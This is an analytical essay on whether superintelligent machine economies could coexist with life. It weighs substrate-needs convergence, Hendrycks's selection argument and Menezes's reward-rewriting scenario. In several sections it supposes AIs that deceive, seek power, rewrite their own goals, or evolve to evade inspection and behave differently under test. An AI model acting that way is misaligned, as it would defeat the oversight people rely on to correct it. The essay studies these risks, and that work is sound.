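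Much of the damage humans did to other species was unplanned. Hunters who killed one of the last mammoths didn't know how few were left. A superintelligence would be much better at foreseeing such effects, and people have sometimes stopped causing harm once they understood it. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, and many humpback populations have recovered well. But planning also makes deliberate extermination possible. New Zealand intends to eliminate rats, stoats and possums from the whole country by 2050 to protect its birds. Greater ability makes it easier both to avoid harming a species and to exterminate it, so ability alone doesn't determine which will happen.

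Apes had no influence over what humans turned out to be like, whereas people are building the machines and can try to shape their goals. If they succeed, the human record overstates the danger to other life. But humans have damaged the living world even though they have always needed it for food and air. Machines might not need it at all, in which case the record understates the danger.

### Whether machines would need life

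James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help keep Earth habitable, thought machines would need the living world too. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times as fast as people and to see us much as we see plants. But he argued that they would share our interest in keeping the planet cool. He thought even electronic life would fail at around 50 °C on a world with oceans, and living things keep the temperature down by helping to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

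Machines could probably keep Earth cool without the help of living things. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years, and a shade that blocked 1% of its light would offset that increase. Living things also act too slowly to help with the machines' own waste heat, because the processes that bury carbon in rock take hundreds of thousands of years.

Losing the biosphere would harm the machines only slightly. Releasing all the carbon in the world's plants would increase the carbon in the air by about half. This would warm the planet by a little under 2 °C before the oceans absorbed some of the gas. The warming would reduce solar panel output by less than 1%. Lovelock's argument is strongest for machines that are still confined to Earth and have no easy way to shade it.

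Bardi also suggests that living cells might make some organic compounds better than any factory in space, and that biological brains might do some kinds of computing with less energy than chips. These uses would give machines a reason to keep Earth's climate stable. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither requires forests or free people. Drug companies already make insulin by growing modified microbes in steel tanks, and a machine that needed neurons could presumably grow them in tanks too.

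A superintelligent system might also value living things for the information in them. A genome a billion letters long takes up 250 megabytes. At that size, genomes for all of the roughly nine million species of animals, plants and other complex life would take up about two petabytes, which fits in a single rack of disks. The genomes wouldn't record how the species live together. A machine that was curious about that would have to keep some ecosystems going while it studied them, but nobody can say how long it would stay curious.

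Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposes a different kind of partnership in *The Space Of Possible Minds*. He uses the word "synthbiosis" for building mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings. He expects the boundary between people and machines to blur as people get brain implants and robots are built with human cells. If that happened, some machines would need living tissue, though not necessarily a biosphere. But synthbiosis is mainly an ethical aim. Levin doesn't claim that machines would be unable to manage without us, and he writes that the best long-term outcome he could hope for is that creative, compassionate successors supplant humanity. His proposal gives people a reason to build machines that value other beings, but it wouldn't protect biological life if machines without those values were built.

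In *Life revolution scenario*, the Japanese researchers Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that humans are too quarrelsome and wasteful to control very powerful technology and should hand power to a society of "digital life forms". At present such a society couldn't maintain itself without human help. The two expect humans and digital life forms to benefit from each other's intelligence until computers can fully reproduce human minds. Human bodies might stay useful after that, until robots surpassed them too. From then on only humans would benefit from the relationship, and Yamakawa and Matsuo say there is no guarantee that the machines would keep whatever friendly values they started with.

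Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that digital agents with human-like minds speak for humanity, since ordinary people would be too slow to influence events. The agents would keep their place only as long as they contributed something to digital society, so the question of usefulness would arise again for them. Yamakawa and Matsuo believe that the ultimate goal of life is the survival of information, and they concede that the only traces of humanity might eventually be patterns in a digital society. That outcome might satisfy their goal even if no biological life survived.

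In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) argues that digital life would have less reason to expand than living things do. An animal can't restart after it dies, and a species preserves its genes only by keeping many of its members alive. A digital life form could save its state, switch off and restart when needed. Most of the population could therefore be dormant at any time, while the rest divided up the work according to a shared goal and checked each other's aims. Such a society might use so few resources that it left plenty for humans, and it might even support them.

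This argument makes a good case that digital life could be thrifty, but a much weaker case that it would be. Yamakawa attributes the wastefulness of living things to greedy groups overwhelming thrifty ones, and he relies on the shared goal to prevent the same thing among machines. Every group would have to keep to that goal, because one that broke away and doubled in size every year would be about a million times larger after twenty years.

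## Selection among machines and the limits of control

A superintelligence that wanted to protect life might still destroy it if it could not control its own parts over the centuries. Landry and Ellen argue that no superintelligence could maintain such control, a theory they call substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, calls it "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine economy compatible with life, and concludes that people can be safe only if they never build a self-sufficient machine economy.

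### The argument in nine steps

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the theory as a chain of claims and tries to show only that they are plausible, without saying whether they are true.

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, model and influence everything around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that the system can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make some parts grow more than the system intended.
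4. Selection favours parts that grow over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system could have.
6. Parts that meet their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the rest.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
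9. The machines therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life as a side effect.

The parts can be programs, chips, robots or whole factories, so the argument applies to a single superintelligence as well as to many. The post compares these parts to the cells of a body. The immune system destroys most cancerous cells, but some escape and kill the body.

Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, explains in *The convergent dynamic we missed* why the parts would keep changing. Hardware wears out, so the machines have to run the mines, chemical works and factories needed to make replacements. Programs learn new things, and new equipment interacts with old. Any change that happens to help a part last longer or spread makes that part more common.

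Suppose two versions of a program run chemical plants, and one version's plants happen to release a gas that protects nearby machinery from corrosion. Those plants last longer, so the economy ends up with more of them and more copies of the version that runs them. If the gas also kills trees, forests will shrink, although no machine intended to harm them or even to release the gas.

Instrumental convergence, unlike selection, depends on a machine's own plans. A machine with modest goals might never plan to gain resources, but its parts could still vary and spread. Giving the first superintelligence good goals would therefore not be enough to keep life safe.

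### How far error correction can go

Selection can act on machines only if they differ. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. It cites Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that, without mutation, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variation in fitness. If all the machines are identical, that rate is zero.

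One reader of Ellen's post objected that a superintelligence could run many copies of itself that kept checking each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. The reader expected almost no lasting corruption before the end of the universe.

A simple version of this method stores several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any hour, which is far worse than ordinary computer memory, and an hourly vote resets any copy that disagrees. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them flip in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about

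3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

The table shows what happens with more copies. The last column is for a billion machines that each hold ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, and run for a billion years.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per hour | Expected errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 11 million |
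| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 40 |
| 13 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.00015 |

Keeping thirteen copies instead of three takes about four times as much memory and cuts the expected errors by a factor of more than 10²⁷. The error rate does have to be extremely low, because even rare errors have been enough for life to evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that cells make at most about one lasting mistake for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy.

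The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If each bit also had a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per hour of a fault that flipped all its copies together, such as a flaw in the voting program, more than five copies would barely help. Engineers can reduce this danger by keeping copies far apart and using different designs, but they can't calculate the chance of a flaw that nobody has thought of.

Voting also protects only stored information. If identical chemical works all released the same harmful gas, their programs would match and the vote would detect nothing. Voting doesn't help either with changes that the system makes on purpose, because a program that has learned something is supposed to differ from the old one. Ellen replied to the reader along these lines, saying that correcting flipped bits is simple, but that doesn't mean a system could catch every computer virus, every error in a neural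 network or every unexpected interaction between automated factories.

Pollution from identical machines may do great damage, but selection can't make it worse unless some machines come to differ in ways that they pass on. A superintelligence that cared about life could lock the software that held its goals, test new designs slowly and treat pollution as an ordinary engineering problem. The theory is right only if harmful variants keep arising through learning and redesign and the system can't stop them.

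### Whether enough control is possible

Several readers of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* thought that the main question was whether any system could have enough control, and Ellen agreed. The proof that none could is outside the post's scope. When one reader asked for a link to it, Ellen answered that discussing the formal reasoning was pointless until people understood the premises and the overall shape of the argument. That may be true of a difficult proof, but the claim of impossibility is unproven until other people have checked it.

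The post's informal case compares the world to three bodies orbiting one another, which form a chaotic system like the weather. But control doesn't require long-range prediction. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit around a point in space, and its operators keep it there by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. This works because they know what to measure and correct the drift while it is small, whereas a machine economy might drift in ways that nobody had thought to measure.

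One reader pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and argued that a superintelligence should be better at this. Another thought the theory described an "incompetent superintelligence" that had neglected to monitor itself. The post's answer is that greater intelligence requires more components, which interact in more ways and have more unforeseeable effects.

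The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts can form 499,500 pairs, and doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. But engineers can limit these interactions by dividing the system into groups. If they split the thousand parts into ten equal groups that interacted only through a few controlled links, about 49,500 pairs would remain, a tenth as many. It would be much harder to divide the air and water that all the parts share.

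Defenders of the theory also mention the Boeing airliner that, despite the company's inspections, lost a door panel in flight in 2024 because workers had left out some bolts. But controls can fail in particular cases and still improve overall. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer even as airlines competed for customers.

Control doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a harmful variant grows by a fraction s each year relative to the rest of the economy, and inspectors find and remove a fraction c of it. Its share is then multiplied by

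(1 + s)(1 − c)

each year, so it dies out if c is greater than s / (1 + s). Landry estimates that selection would destroy Earth's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen's reasons for expecting it to be so fast include that machines would start with ready-made abilities, copy code quickly and build new hardware in days to months. The estimate isn't absurd. A variant that started as a trillionth of the economy and grew 5.7% a year faster than the rest would make up half of it in 500 years. But if inspectors removed 6% of the variant each year, it would disappear.

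Ellen's most convincing reply is that inspectors can remove only what they detect, so c is zero for any variant they can't detect. Every improvement in inspection therefore leaves behind the variants that are best at escaping it.

In a similar case, Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in computer simulations, tried to keep simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it had sped up. The main population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to pause their copying in the test environment. They were much too simple to plan this. But Ofria noticed the problem because he could see the main population as well as the test results, and a superintelligence could also use several independent checks.

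Large animals show that control can improve with size. Elephants have many more cells than people, any of which could turn cancerous, but they seem to die of cancer less often. They have about twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, whereas people have one. However, elephants evolved this defence because cancer kills them. Ellen argues that a check designed to protect humans, by contrast, would slow the machines' growth without helping them survive, so selection would tend to remove it. The system would have to protect the check deliberately, perhaps by storing it with the kind of redundancy described above.

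### Whether machines would make Earth unfit for life

Even uncontrolled machines would not necessarily kill everything. Ellen notes that making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C and that computers run best when very cold, and either extreme would kill people. But factories need these extremes only indoors, and machines that tolerate a wide range of outdoor conditions have less reason to change them. Ellen considers temperature a misleading example because it is easy to measure and control, and expects the danger to come from countless subtler conditions. That could be right, but it is hard to test without knowing what they are.

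Selection also favours a part only if it does better than its rivals. A chemical plant that protected its own machinery would spread, but one that improved the air for every machine on Earth would help its rivals just as much and gain no advantage. Selection should therefore produce local changes much more readily than planet-wide ones.

Planet-wide harm could still come from waste. Around 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product that was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Their spread didn't depend on this harm. Many of the threatened organisms survived where there was no oxygen, and their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts, but people could not survive in such limited refuges.

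The reader who proposed checking software also suggested that a superintelligence could put most of its infrastructure on planets where nobody lived. Ellen replied that this assumed the system could stay aligned, which was the point in dispute. Elsewhere, Ellen has compared the idea to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island, because even if most machines left, those that stayed would multiply. This is a good answer if the machines are independent. But distance would make control easier, because a spacecraft approaching Earth is much easier to detect than a subtle change in one of a billion factories.

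The reader also suggested that the superintelligence could move human minds into computers, rebuild itself out of biological material or, as a last resort, shut itself down. Ellen doesn't think that copied minds would be human, or that a system made of living tissue would still be artificial. Copying minds would not count as coexistence in any case, and a shutdown would leave no superintelligence to coexist with. Rebuilding in living tissue might count as coexistence, if such a system could still be superintelligent.

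*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also considers whether machines would stop once only a few pockets of life were left and there was little to gain from destroying them. It answers that sceptics have to explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits forever. But the theory is that coexistence is impossible, so its defenders need to show that no part could stay off limits forever.

### Impossibility or a growing risk

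The argument identifies a serious risk, but it doesn't show that coexistence is impossible. If the chance of losing control in any century is p, and stays the same, the chance of keeping control for n centuries is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls towards zero as n grows. At 1% a century, life would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every century, the total chance of failure would never exceed 2%, however long the machines ran.

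The theory therefore holds only if no system could make the risk fall fast enough. Redundancy can reduce the risk from random copying errors that quickly, using few extra resources. Nobody knows whether anything comparable is possible for learned changes and physical side effects.

Control also doesn't have to last forever. One reader suspected that the proof relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, but the post's author denied this. The brightening Sun will probably make Earth too hot for plants and animals in about a billion years. A system that kept its parts under control until then would have done them no harm.

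### Competition and domestication

Selection among AI systems could start long before machines are self-sufficient. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AIs. According to Boudry and Friederich, he relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin considered sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, some do better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since they differ and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to choose whatever agents beat their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to deceive and seek power.

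"Selfish" has an unusually broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. By this definition, an AI would be behaving selfishly if it helped people build successors that were more intelligent and harder to understand, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders have stopped the aggressive ones from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI developers still decide which systems to release and which to abandon, and they can make large changes in one step or borrow ideas from competitors. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but selection by people produces the traits they want. Those traits can still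 be dangerous, because some people want fighting dogs or lethal military AIs.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side. It argues that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes them more likely to flatter their users than to dominate them. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument, admits that domestication has been superficial in animals. Dogs sometimes bite, and cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. It says developers should aim for AIs without a hint of self-preservation.

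One weakness of the comparison is that breeders can select only for what they can see, as Darwin observed, so an AI that behaved well in tests might behave differently elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Ofria's organisms weaken this answer, because they evolved to evade a test without having any intentions. Boudry and Friederich's argument shows only that Hendrycks hasn't shown why evolution would make AIs selfish. It doesn't show that AIs would be safe, because it deliberately leaves out instrumental convergence.

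They do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", which reproduce and compete without human supervision. AIs in a self-sufficient machine economy might well do this. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* notes that AI systems already have a substantial and growing role in designing their successors, although people at first decide which ones get computing power.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that restricting AIs that people judge to be self-directed can give aligned AIs an evolutionary advantage, but that this advantage may end when the restrictions do. People may also stop doing what keeps AIs aligned, because those who stop avoid the burden and still share the benefits. Under the paper's assumptions, the human population could shrink but never reach zero, because AIs need people to reproduce. A self-sufficient machine economy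 would remove that protection.

### Two AI-run states

In the Scientific American article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, the biologist Bush (2023) imagines two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful, might conquer the first, and might eventually get rid of its own citizens.

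How much this matters depends on how much caring for people slows growth. An economy would have to double roughly 50 times to go from using as much power as today's data centres to using the Sun's output. If caring for people slowed growth by 10%, the kinder country would manage only 45 doublings in the time the ruthless one took to complete 50, and would end up a thirty-second of its size. If it slowed growth by 0.1%, the kinder country would be only about 3% smaller. The danger would be greatest early on, when both countries were small and caring for people took a larger share of their resources.

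Bush sees some reason for optimism. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and some came to live inside them. He hopes that people might likewise survive, with machines going out into the solar system and leaving Earth to them, but he thinks people should try to keep an economic role.

### Superintelligences outside evolution

Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that a superintelligence will want to persist only if it is part of an evolutionary process, and that one designed by people would eventually change its own goal to something trivial and stop doing anything.

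Menezes gives the example of a sliding puzzle. A program gets 100 points when the tiles are in order and loses one point for each move. If the puzzle takes two moves to solve, the best possible score is 98. But a program able to change its scoring rule could give itself an infinite score for any arrangement, and would then have no reason to move a tile. Menezes thinks people could not prevent this, because a superintelligence could find a way around any protection they designed.

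The conclusion depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. Under the original rule, changing the rule scores −1 after one move and leaves the tiles out of order, so the program would do better to solve the puzzle. This is why Bostrom expects most agents to preserve their goals. Menezes's argument works better for a machine whose final goal is a high score.

Even if Menezes is right, the machine could do a great deal of damage or start an evolutionary process among other machines before it became inert. He therefore concludes that a designed superintelligence is more dangerous when its goals are better protected, because it stays active for longer. People who wanted useful machines would also replace inert ones, which would favour machines that kept working.

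### One dominant system or many

Writers disagree about whether life would be safer with one dominant superintelligence or with many. A single system could limit its own growth without losing to a rival, but nobody could correct it if its goals were bad. Several systems could restrain each other, but they might also race or fight.

The following figures are illustrative. They give the chance that life survives, assuming that each system independently has the same chance of wanting to protect life and continuing to do so.

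| Situation | If each system has a 70% chance | If each system has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | 70% | 30% |
| Five systems, any one of which can ruin Earth | 17% | 0.2% |
| Five systems, with a majority able to restrain the rest | 84% | 16% |
| Five systems, any one of which can protect Earth | 99.8% | 83% |

Much of the disagreement is about which row of the table is realistic. Hendrycks and Bush expect competition to reward the systems that care least about people, which is close to the second row. For example, one system that kept expanding could overheat the planet with its waste heat, however restrained the others were. Thompson is more hopeful about competition between systems because people could move from one to another, but that helps only while the systems want something from people.

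Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when they could direct their own development. This is plausible for one dominant system but less so for many, because competition can lead to results that no competitor intended, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge.

Landry and Ellen don't think a single system would solve the problem, because its parts could still compete. The system would also have no backup. When cancer kills an animal, the rest of the species survives, but a failure in a system that ran the whole planet could affect everything on it.

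Several systems that inspected one another and jointly enforced limits might avoid some of the dangers of both arrangements. They would work like a majority vote among copies of a stored bit, which fails if most of the copies are corrupted at once. Systems built with similar methods and data might likewise all go wrong in the same way. If each system were more likely to be bad than good, a majority would protect life less reliably than a single system chosen at random.
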